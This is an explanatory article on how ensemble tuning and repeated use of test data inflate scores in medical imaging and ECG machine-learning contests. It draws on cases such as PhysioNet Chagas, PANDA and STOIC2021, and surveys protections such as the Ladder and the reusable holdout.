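The median score fell from 0.275 on the REDS-II test recordings to 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil. Neither score had guided any team's choices, so selection does not explain the fall. Nearly every competitive team's score fell, and the top 11 teams' lead over the third group shrank to 0.01. Reyna and colleagues attribute the fall to the ELSA-Brasil patients' lack of symptoms, which is plausible because an infection that has not affected the heart leaves little for an ECG to record.

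### What happened to the ensembles

The second-placed team, DlaskaLabMUI, published scores that help separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of choosing. In *Transformer–xLSTM Ensembles for ECG-based Chagas Disease Detection*, Nicolson, Lunelli and colleagues tried an ensemble of five copies of one model and an ensemble of different models, which they selected using internal data.

| | Internal test | REDS-II, validation |
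|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.475 | 0.410 |
| Five copies of that model | 0.489 | 0.436 |
| Selected mixed ensemble | 0.511 | 0.440 |

On the contest's data, the gain from averaging five copies grew from 0.014 to 0.026, while the mixed ensemble's further gain shrank from 0.022 to 0.004, a difference of about three infected recordings. The change of source was the same for all three rows, so the shrinking gain suggests selection on the internal data. This evidence is weak because the internal test set probably had only about 800 infected recordings, and chance could produce a change of this size.

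Differences between data sources could also inflate internal scores in this contest. Every patient in one public training source, SaMi-Trop, was infected, and the organisers assumed that nobody in another, the German PTB-XL collection, was. Reyna and colleagues found that a simple classifier could often tell which database an ECG came from, partly by power-line interference. A model could therefore get these labels right without detecting disease. One of Nicolson and colleagues' models had an AUC of 1.00 on these two sources combined, but 0.86 on the third, where both infected and uninfected patients came from Brazil. The perfect score may partly reflect recognition of the source. A score inflated in this way would fall on new data even if nobody had used test scores to select models.

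This may have affected Bug Busters too. The team trained five networks in sequence and stacked them with a second model. In *A Cascading Multi-Stage Deep Learning Approach for Detecting Chagas Disease from Electrocardiograms*, Sandelin, Orabe and colleagues report an average score of 0.495 in their own cross-validation, compared with 0.369 in the contest's validation. They suspect overfitting to the training set, but warn that the two scores are not directly comparable. The drop of 0.126 reflects both tuning and a change of data source. The score then fell from 0.369 to 0.271 on the REDS-II test recordings, which did not come from a new source.

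Ahus AIM also averaged five models (Stenhede and Ranjbar, 2026, *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms*), but its score fell by only 0.023 when tested on data from the same source. Knowing that a team used an ensemble is therefore not enough to predict a large drop on such data.

CinCo Amigos had the best ELSA-Brasil score, finding 46 of the 280 infected people there, against 35 for the contest winner. The team's paper, *Two-Stage Domain Adversarial Learning to Identify Chagas Disease from ECG* (Wang, Syversen and Ding, 2025), describes a training method that discourages a network from using features that identify the data's source, which is meant to reduce the effect of distribution shift. This method may have helped, but DEbuggers and FjordNet, two other teams whose paper titles mention the same general method, scored only 0.104 and 0.100, close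 to the median.

After the contest, the organisers averaged the outputs of the ten ranked entries with the best test scores. This ensemble's mean test score was 0.295, above its members' average of 0.266 but below Biomed-Cardio's 0.323. Reyna and colleagues emphasise its score of 0.146 on the "fully unseen" ELSA-Brasil data. The entries were built without those data, but the organisers used them to choose the ten, because ELSA-Brasil counted for a third of the mean test score. The ensemble has no fitted weights, so the bias from this choice is probably small. Its AUC on ELSA-Brasil was 0.598, hardly better than the 0.595 of a model published before the contest.

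### Prostate biopsies from two continents

The PANDA contest, held on Kaggle in 2020, tested grading of prostate cancer from microscope images of biopsies. It drew 1,010 teams, which submitted 34,262 versions of their algorithms. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, describe four stages:

1. Teams trained on 10,616 biopsies from one centre in the Netherlands and one in Sweden.
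2. During the contest, they could see scores on a tuning set of 393 biopsies from the same centres.
3. The organisers scored every version on 545 more biopsies from those centres, but kept these scores hidden until the end.
4. After the contest, they ran 15 selected teams' algorithms on 741 biopsies from the United States and 330 from another laboratory in Stockholm.

The score was quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with expert pathologists and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

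| Stage | Algorithms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning set | Many of the 1,010 teams | 0.80–0.90 |
| Hidden internal set | 15 selected | 0.931 |
| United States | Same 15 | 0.862 |
| Stockholm | Same 15 | 0.868 |

The two rows cover different teams, so the rise from the first to the second doesn't mean that scores improved. Bulten and colleagues plotted each team's tuning score against its internal score and found that the many teams scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 kept their performance. Thousands of submissions therefore did not cause a large general fall in scores on new patients from the same centres.

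Selection also explains little of the drop in scores on external data. The organisers chose the 15 algorithms partly by their internal scores, which could have inflated the internal result of 0.931. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.007. Even if the 15 were the top scorers among 1,010 equally good algorithms whose scores correlated at 0.9, selection would inflate their average by only about 0.005.

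Before blaming the algorithms for the rest, one has to check the mix of cancers. Kappa can be written as

κ = 1 − D/E,

where D is the average squared difference between the algorithm's grade and the pathologists', and E is what that average would be if the algorithm's grades were shuffled among the biopsies. If the algorithm uses each grade as often as the pathologists do, E is twice the variance of the pathologists' grades. With benign biopsies counted as 0 and cancers graded from 1 to 5, E is about 6.1 for the internal set, 3.3 for the American set and 4.9 for the Stockholm set. The American set has the lowest value because it contains few high-grade cancers.

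A kappa of 0.931 on the internal set means that D is about 0.42. The same D would give a kappa of 0.874 in the United States and 0.915 in Stockholm. The mix of grades could therefore account for most of the fall in kappa in the United States, but only about a quarter of the fall in Stockholm. This calculation is rough because high-grade cancers also allow larger errors.

Kappa understates a more serious change, the rise in benign biopsies called cancer. Calling a benign biopsy a grade 1 cancer adds only 1 to the squared difference, but it could lead to unnecessary treatment. For an algorithm of typical accuracy, the share of benign biopsies correctly called benign fell from 92.9% on the internal set to 75.2% in the United States and 84.3% in Stockholm. It still detected about 98% or more of cancers. Bulten and colleagues attribute the false alarms to distribution shift and to decision thresholds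 that teams had set using only the European tuning data. They found that American and European pathologists agreed closely, so different grading standards are an unlikely cause.

All 15 algorithms were ensembles. Without an individual model or an untuned average for comparison, the results can't show whether ensemble tuning made the false alarms worse.

### COVID-19 lung scans

The COVID-19-20 contest, on outlining lung damage in CT scans, does allow such a comparison. *Rapid Artificial Intelligence Solutions in a Pandemic* (Roth, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, which used 199 scans from a Chinese source for training and 50 for validation. Teams could submit validation results once a day and see their scores on a leaderboard. The test set had 23 more scans from that source and 23 from an American source new to the teams.

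The top Dice score was 0.771 in validation and 0.666 in testing. The test winner scored 0.734 on the Chinese scans and 0.598 on the American ones. Of the 0.105 drop, about 0.037 came from moving from validation to new scans from the same source, and about 0.068 came from making half the test set American. These figures are approximate because 0.771 was the best of 225 teams' validation scores and may belong to a different team than the test winner.

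Roth and colleagues mark six of the top ten entries as ensembles, though not the winner's. Four teams in the top ten gave a validation score for what appears to be their final method:

| Team and method | Validation | Chinese test scans | American test scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, weighted ensemble | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.561 |
| 65, ensemble chosen by cross-validation | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.559 |
| 29, one network | 0.744 | 0.722 | 0.545 |
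| 15, two networks in sequence | 0.757 | 0.717 | 0.581 |

Teams 29 and 15 didn't combine models' outputs, so they had no ensemble weights to tune. Their scores fell by 0.022 and 0.040 on new Chinese scans, about the same as the ensembles' 0.039 and 0.007. All four teams' scores then fell by between 0.136 and 0.177 on the American scans. If ensemble tuning were the main cause of these drops, the ensembles' scores should have fallen further than the other two.

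Team 65 had automatically compared combinations of two to four models, but used cross-validation on the training data. Its best cross-validated score was 0.729, the same as its score on the Chinese test scans, so this search caused no visible inflation.

Each half has only 23 scans, too few to detect small effects. Team 31's fall of 0.039 has a standard error of about 0.05, while its fall of 0.168 on the American scans is a little over twice its standard error. The similar falls in the other rows add less evidence than they seem to, because all the teams were tested on the same scans.

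The American scans may also not have been new to every team. Team 31 had improved its internal score by training on extra unlabelled scans from a public archive, but noticed that some of them were also in the test set and submitted an ensemble trained without them. The winning team used unlabelled scans from the same archive, so it may have trained on some test images, though not on their correct outlines. It beat an entry that used no extra data by only 0.005 on the American scans, so any advantage was probably small.

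### Rank agreement in rheumatoid arthritis

Contest organisers sometimes use new patients to check whether a ranking holds, rather than to compare scores. *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Develop Machine Learning Models* (Sun, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes the rheumatoid arthritis DREAM challenge, in which algorithms measured joint damage on X-rays of hands, wrists and feet. The organisers gave teams 367 sets of images for training and used 119 for the leaderboard and 188 for the final ranking. They later ran the algorithms on 50 sets from another clinical trial, whose X-rays were of lower quality.

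The concordance index between the two rankings is the share of pairs of algorithms that keep the same order. It was 0.71 for overall damage, 0.78 for narrowed joints and 0.82 for bone erosion, where 0.5 would mean a random order. With 13 algorithms there are 78 pairs, so 0.71 means that about 23 pairs changed order. On the new images, teams that had not won did best at measuring overall damage and narrowed joints.

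These figures suggest that the final ranking was not mostly luck, but they don't measure selection optimism. If every score were too good by the same amount, the order would stay the same and the index would still be 1. A change in order is equally hard to interpret, because with 50 sets of images it could happen by chance, or because some algorithms work better on poor X-rays.

Sun and colleagues also built ensembles by averaging the top two algorithms, then the top three and so on. They found improvements with the top nine for overall damage, up to five for narrowed joints and up to ten for erosion. They used the final evaluation images both to rank the algorithms and to compare the ensembles, so they chose the best number of members on the test set. The main article gives no ensemble scores for the 50 new sets, where running each chosen ensemble once would have given a fair result.

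### What an external fall proves about ensemble tuning

If a score falls at a new hospital by more than chance would explain, the earlier score doesn't describe performance there. The fall may still have a cause other than overfitting the ensemble. In the COVID-19-20 contest, the scores of entries with no ensemble weights fell just as far, and selection explained little of the fall in the autism blend's score on EU-AIMS.

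Nor does a stable or higher external score, like the mammography algorithms' at Karolinska, rule out selection optimism.

Tuning can also make an ensemble score lower on data from other sources without inflating its original score, as happened with the weighted average in Asare's brain-scan study. Testing on new data from the same source would not have revealed that weakness, but comparing the ensemble with a simple average of the same networks did.

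The most informative test compares a tuned ensemble with an untuned ensemble of the same models, first on new patients from the original source and then on patients from a new hospital. If the tuned ensemble's score drops more on new patients from the original source, the extra drop estimates how much selecting it by its test score had inflated that score. If its score drops more only at the new hospital, the fitted weights have transferred badly.

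The PhysioNet organisers could measure the first effect without collecting any more ECGs. Because teams submitted code, the organisers could run all 372 entries that ran successfully during the official phase on the REDS-II test recordings. For each team, they could then measure how much the chosen entry's lead over the team's other entries shrank between the validation and test scores. The average shrinkage across teams would estimate the bias from choosing an entry by its validation score.

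## How contests restrict access to their test data

Contest organisers can limit what teams learn about the test patients, although they can't stop teams from favouring whatever scores highest. Each common rule withholds different information, so each prevents a different kind of ensemble tuning.

| Rule | What teams don't get | Tuning it prevents | Tuning still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | Correct answers for test patients | Fitting weights directly, or searching thousands of combinations by computer | Comparing ensembles by their returned scores |
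| Hidden scores | Scores on the final patients | Choosing members, weights or thresholds by final score | Tuning to a public leaderboard |
| Submission limit | All but a few scores | Long step-by-step searches | A few large choices, or more through extra accounts |
| One final submission | Final scores of the alternatives | Reporting the best of several ensembles | Any choice made earlier on other data |
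| Code run by organisers | The test images | Editing predictions for particular patients | Resubmitting the code with new weights |
| Second test set, opened after methods are frozen | Everything about those patients | All tuning to those patients | Choosing again once the scores are out |

Contests often relax the single-submission rule. In a contest to predict how arthritis patients respond to a drug, teams practised on a held-out part of the training data, and the organisers scored each team's last two submissions on the test patients (*Crowdsourced assessment of common genetic contribution to predicting anti-TNF treatment response*). If a contest counts the better of two equally good entries whose scores correlate at 0.9, the best-of-K formula implies that the counted score exceeds the entry's true performance by only 0.18 standard errors on average.

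Under a strict rule, a team can lose because of an innocent mistake. In the CHAOS task of outlining the liver on CT, the team PKDIA lost the conference session because it submitted its outlines in reversed orientation. Its corrected entry scored 82.46, two points above the winner's score. A practice run like the one in ISLES'22 can catch such errors without revealing anything about the patients in the final test set.

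### Who trains and runs the algorithms

STOIC2021, a contest to predict severe COVID-19 from CT scans, combined several of these rules. *The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge* (Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three contest formats by how much of the work the organisers do.

| Format | Who trains the model | Who runs it on test patients | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
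| Type 1: released test data | Team | Team | Teams can alter individual predictions |
| Type 2: submitted algorithm | Team | Organisers | Teams can still tune to returned scores |
| Type 3: submitted training code | Organisers | Organisers | Expensive computing, and code that fails to run |

In the qualification phase, teams trained on 2,000 public scans and submitted algorithms. They could test one version a week on 200 patients and see the score on a public leaderboard. To qualify for the final, each team then had one submission scored on a separate group of patients.

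The weekly limit allowed each team about 16 submissions in the time available. If submissions were scored by their accuracy on a yes-or-no question about 200 patients, the formula for Hardt's random-vote method gives a worst-case public score of 59% from 16 useless submissions, compared with 72% if teams could submit daily. The 30 teams made 119 successful submissions, about four each.

In the final phase, the organisers trained the teams' code on scans from 9,724 patients, most of which the teams never saw. Error messages could have leaked information, so the organisers checked them for private data and hints about performance before passing them on. Only three of the eight submissions finished training at the first attempt. Three more succeeded after a trial on public data and a second round, in which teams could fix their code but not change their methods.

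This format suits ensembles that can be fitted automatically. A team can write code that trains several networks and fits their weights by cross-validation on the private training data. The winning team's code averaged five networks from five-fold cross-validation. All the finalists whose code ran improved on their qualification entries, which were trained on far less data.

Having organisers train the models doesn't by itself prevent teams from selecting on test scores. If organisers trained ten versions for a team and returned all ten scores, the team could still pick the one that scored highest by luck. STOIC2021 protected against this by limiting teams' submissions and the scores they received.

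The organisers also averaged the predictions of the three best finalists and reported an AUC of 0.817, against 0.815 for the winner. They picked the three by their scores on the same test set, separately for severe disease and for the presence of COVID-19. The gain of 0.002 is too small to show that combining them helped. On a subgroup of 367 patients, the ensemble's AUC had a 95% interval from 0.706 to 0.848.

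### The Ladder

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard method, withholds small changes in score. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and the leaderboard then works as follows:

1. Show the team's first score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
2. Calculate each later score privately.
3. If it beats the score on display by more than η, show the new score, again rounded.
4. Otherwise, show the old score again.

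In this invented example, η is 2 percentage points.

| Submission | Actual accuracy | Needed for a new score | Accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.3% | – | 80% |
| Average of three networks | 81.4% | Above 82% | 80% |
| Same average without one network | 81.9% | Above 82% | 80% |
| Weighted average | 79.6% | Above 82% | 80% |
| Average of retrained networks | 82.7% | Above 82% | 82% |
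| Retrained networks with new weights | 83.5% | Above 84% | 82% |

On an ordinary leaderboard, the team would have seen that dropping one network gained half a point. With the Ladder, the team can't tell the second, third and fourth submissions apart, so it can't use their scores to tune the ensemble.

Each new score must improve on the last by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η improvements. This limits the number of sequences of answers a team could receive, and so the number of models it could submit. The proof treats all those models as if they had been fixed in advance and bounds the largest error among them.

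For k submissions, n test patients and any margin ε, Blum and Hardt prove that

Pr(|lowest true error so far − error shown| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log(4k/η) + 1).

With a suitable η, the leaderboard's error grows at most in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard. The guarantee covers only the best submission so far, so the Ladder doesn't have to release a score for every submission.

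This is a large theoretical improvement, but the guarantee is almost useless at the size of most medical contests. With 100 submissions and 200 patients, the inequality guarantees at 95% confidence only that the displayed accuracy is within 57 percentage points of the truth, even with the best choice of η. With 5,000 patients, the margin is 19 points, and bringing it near 3 points takes about a million patients. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the rate from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness, but the rate alone doesn't give a margin for a particular contest.

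The Ladder can do much better in practice than its worst-case guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its step size using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far. They attacked it with a random-vote method adapted to exploit the Ladder. On 4,000 public labels, the resulting bias was no larger than the chance error expected from testing the same number of random submissions.

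Blum and Hardt also replayed the real submissions from Kaggle's photo-quality contest. The Ladder swapped two of the top ten places on the private leaderboard and rearranged three on the public one, and the differences were not statistically significant. An organiser could have used it in that contest without changing the ranking much.

The automatic step size has a drawback for ensembles. Two ensembles that share most of their members differ on few patients, so the standard error of their difference is small, and so is the step. If exactly one of them is right on four of 200 patients, the step is about 1 percentage point, or two patients. The test also has a significance level of roughly 0.15, so a change with no real benefit has about a one-in-seven chance of passing on the first try.

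Extra accounts weaken the protection further, because each gets its own ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee that, for a given accuracy, requires test cases in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that the contest doesn't have to trust teams to register only once.

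### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a different approach, called Thresholdout. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on a holdout set that the team can't inspect. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the team receives the holdout score with random noise added. Otherwise, the team learns only that the two are close.

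Suppose the threshold is 2 points, and a team uses its validation set in place of the training set. An ensemble scores 84% in validation and 83% on the holdout, so the team learns only that its 84% is about right. After more tuning, the validation score rises to 88% but the holdout score stays at 83%. The team now receives 83% plus or minus some random noise, and learns that most of its apparent progress was overfitting. (The paper's introduction describes the blurred number as the training average, which appears to be a slip, since the team could calculate that itself.)

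The number of questions a team can use the holdout to answer grows exponentially with the number of cases, provided the team overfits only a limited number of times. That limit can grow at most with the square of the number of cases. These are only growth rates, so they don't mean that a team can safely answer thousands of questions with 200 patients.

The method also depends on several conditions:

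- The holdout cases must be independent draws from one population. Several scans from one patient would violate this, and a new hospital would be outside the guarantee.
- The team must have no other access to the holdout data.
- The score must be an average of per-case values between 0 and 1. Accuracy and Dice qualify, but AUC doesn't, because it compares pairs of patients.
- The organiser must stop answering once the allowance for overfitting runs out.

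The training score would be a poor comparison for networks that memorise their training images, because their training and holdout scores would nearly always differ and every question would use up some of the allowance.

A second method from Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, accepts any yes-or-no question, such as whether an AUC is at least 0.85. It works well when nearly all the answers are the same. If a team asks 60 questions and the organiser stops after three unexpected answers, there are only 36,051 possible sets of answers. Without that limit there are 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion. With 36,051 possible final ensembles, the reported score could still be inflated by about 4 standard errors if the ensembles' scores were independent, so the method still needs a reasonably large test set.

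### Use in biomedical contests

The organisers of DREAM, a series of biomedical contests, adapted the Ladder for small datasets. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the original Ladder can overfit badly when the sample is small. The proposed replacement, LadderBoot, shows a score averaged over random resamples of the test cases instead of the exact score. It also uses resampling to decide whether a new submission is good enough to update the score, so it works for measures such as AUC.

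*Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* (Cichońska, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a DREAM contest on how strongly drug-like compounds bind to proteins, which used a modified LadderBoot. In one practice round, teams could submit once a day for 60 days. The organisers compared each submission with the team's previous one on 10,000 resamples and updated the score only if the Bayes factor exceeded 3. DREAM's software calculates this factor as the number of resamples the new entry wins divided by the number it loses, so an entry had to win more than three quarters of them.

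That test is fairly easy to pass, since an equally good entry would pass about a quarter of the time by chance. The final ranking was better protected because it used 394 new measurements on 25 compounds that had not appeared in the first test set.

Participants in this contest predicted laboratory measurements rather than patients' diagnoses. Contests that use patient data have mostly relied on simpler restrictions, and examples that use Thresholdout are hard to find. One reason may be that a hidden final test set is easier to explain to participants, and it protects the final ranking whatever happens on the public leaderboard.

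The organisers of a leukaemia contest tried another way to limit what teams learned about the test data. They had only 100 test patients, whom they used for both the leaderboard and the final evaluation. According to *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis*, teams could submit once a week for 12 weeks, and each week's scores came from a different random selection of about 75 patients.

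Changing the patients from week to week makes small improvements harder to detect, because the score of an unchanged algorithm with 80% accuracy would typically move by about 3 points. But if the final score averages over all 100 patients, a team keeps three quarters of any lucky gain on the 75 it was scored on. A separate final group would have removed that advantage but left even fewer patients for the leaderboard.

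### Repeated submissions in CHAOS

At the conference, CHAOS teams had little time with the test scans, which gave good protection against tuning methods to them. The organisers lost much of that protection when they opened an online leaderboard with unlimited submissions. The CT liver task received 14 submissions at the conference and 379 online.

Kavur and colleagues tried several ways to prevent teams from tuning to the online scores and found no complete solution. They consider three measures useful but insufficient: limiting submissions, requiring an official university or company email address, and requiring a written description of the method. They included an online result in their paper only if it was supported by public code, a document explaining the method or references to the method's earlier use. Such evidence can confirm that a method exists, but it doesn't show how many versions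 the team tried.

They also suggest accepting programs instead of predictions, though organisers would still need to limit the scores they return.

Combining the top methods by majority vote often beats the best single method, but Kavur and colleagues urge caution about dependence between training and test data when researchers build such ensembles. This warning applies to organisers as much as to teams. If the methods are chosen by their test scores, the test data have influenced the ensemble even when every vote counts equally.

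### Fourteen PANORAMA cases in both datasets

All these rules depend on the datasets being separate. PANORAMA, the pancreatic cancer contest, had 2,238 public training cases and a hidden tuning set of 100, which supplied the scores on its development leaderboard. In January 2025 an organiser posting as NataliaAlves (2025) announced in *Re-evaluation of the Development Phase* that 14 of the 100 tuning cases were also in the training set. The organisers removed them and recalculated the scores on the remaining 86.

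An overlap of this size can lead a team to choose the wrong ensemble. Suppose ensemble X is 82% accurate on new patients and has memorised none of the test cases, while Y is 80% accurate on new patients but has memorised the 14 duplicates. On the original 100 cases, X would be expected to score 82% and Y 82.8%. Removing the duplicates would put X ahead. Ensemble weights fitted to the original cases would likewise favour the networks that had memorised the most.

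The scores changed little, and all the new ones fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. That is weak reassurance, because intervals from 100 cases are wide. The ranking of submissions within each team also stayed the same, which matters more because teams used this leaderboard to choose what to enter in the final. A team might still have abandoned an idea earlier because of an inflated score.

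The final test set was separate, so the overlap could have led to poor choices without inflating the final scores. But in the autism contest, the overlap was with the private test set. Organisers can check for overlap before a contest by comparing patient identifiers and searching for near-identical images, including across hospitals that contribute to the same public collections.

### When the test set stays in use

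A test set protects less against inflated results each time researchers use its scores to make another choice. On a permanent leaderboard, teams can keep submitting new ensembles, and newcomers can copy methods that have scored well. Even if each team may submit only once, the field as a whole can still gradually adapt to the test set.

In *Open Leaderboard*, a participant posting as culrich (2022) complained on a contest forum about "crazy big ensembles" and teams that overfit the test set with hundreds of submissions. The participant asked for every entry to state whether it was an ensemble, whether it used extra data or pretrained models, and whether the team had also trained on the validation set. An organiser agreed and proposed a questionnaire with human review. These details would make comparisons fairer, but measuring how much opportunity a team had to overfit would also require knowing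 how many entries it submitted and how many variants it left unsubmitted.

After the contest, the STOIC2021 organisers reopened their 200-patient qualification set for regular submissions but made their other qualification set available only on request. This keeps the restricted set useful for longer, provided they don't grant requests so freely that it becomes another leaderboard.

When organisers build an ensemble from scores on a private test set, that set can no longer test the ensemble independently. In the drug-binding contest, Cichońska and colleagues added the best models to an average one at a time and found the highest correlation when it included four teams. They ranked the teams, chose the number four and scored the ensemble on the same data. They then measured 81 new drug–protein pairs, which gave fresh evidence. But they had picked the pairs using an ensemble's predictions,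 so the new measurements tested its most interesting predictions rather than its accuracy on a random sample.

Medical researchers sometimes don't have new patients on whom to test each update to a model. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) proposes releasing only whether each modification passes or fails, and controlling the chance of approving any unacceptable one. With five modifications, the possible sequences of passes and failures form a tree of 31 tests. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among them would require p < 0.0016 for each. The paper uses less conservative procedures that can transfer a test's share of the error rate to later tests once a modification passes. The method is meant to make reuse practical with the small samples common in medicine, but it supports a series of planned decisions, not an unrestricted search for the best ensemble weights.

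### A sound procedure for ensemble weights

A team that wants a fair score for a tuned ensemble can follow these steps:

1. Set aside the final test patients, keeping all scans from one person together, and check for duplicates.
2. Obtain each model's predictions for patients it did not train on, either from a separate validation set or by cross-validation within the remaining data.
3. Use only those predictions to choose the members, weights and decision threshold. Choose the best single model in the same way, and keep a simple average as another comparison.
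4. Record the finished methods and the planned analysis before seeing any test scores.
5. Run the ensemble and both comparison methods once on the final patients. Report all the scores and the uncertainty in their differences.
6. Disclose every combination tried, including abandoned ones, and which patients influenced each choice. For an automated search, publish the candidate list, search rule and code.

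If the team changes the weights after step 5, the final patients become validation data, and the new ensemble needs a test on new patients. The team can repeat the test on the same patients after a technical failure, provided it changes only the faulty code and discloses the repeat.

Nested cross-validation is an alternative when the team can't spare a final test set, provided every round chooses the members and weights afresh.

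Organisers combining finished contest entries can choose the members and weights by cross-fitting within the private test set. As with Asare's stacker, the resulting score is not comparable with the scores of entries built without those labels.

### The cost when patients are scarce

Suppose a team has 300 patients and expects an accuracy of about 80%.

| Plan | Patients for training and tuning | Patients scored | Standard error |
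|---|---|---|---|
| Final test on 100 patients | 200 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| Final test on 60 patients | 240 | 60 | 5.2 points |
| Nested five-fold cross-validation | 240 in each round | 300 | About 2.3 points |

The last standard error is approximate because the five rounds share most of their training patients. Nested cross-validation scores every patient, but it doesn't test one finished ensemble, and it requires much more computing. With five outer rounds, each using five inner folds and one retraining, each candidate model requires 30 training runs, so ten models require 300.

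A team can reserve more patients for the final test by giving up some tuning. For example, if it decides beforehand to average five networks equally, it doesn't need any patients for fitting weights. When there are few patients, it may lose little by doing this, as the melanoma contest suggests.

When few patients are available for testing, the honest choice is sometimes to report a validation score and label it as one. At 80% accuracy, a test on 20 patients has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a disastrous failure but too large to show whether one ensemble is slightly better than another.

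### What reporting guidelines ask for

*BIAS* (2019) is a reporting guideline for biomedical image contests, with a checklist intended to help journal editors review them. In one item, organisers describe how teams submit results and whether they can evaluate their algorithms before the final submission. Another lists combining algorithms into ensembles as a possible further analysis. Neither item covers how many combinations the organisers tried or which patients they used to choose the members and weights.

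In *Auditing Significance, Metric Choice, and Demographic Fairness in Medical AI Challenges*, Lubonja, Bassi and colleagues (2025) say that contests rarely test whether differences between scores are statistically significant. They say few organisers use the existing tools for this because the tools are difficult to use, and they offer one that automatically compares every pair of entries. When they applied it to 19 methods for outlining organs, they could not establish a definite top three.

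Such a tool can correct only for comparisons among the entries it receives, not for ensembles that a team tried on the same patients but did not submit to it.
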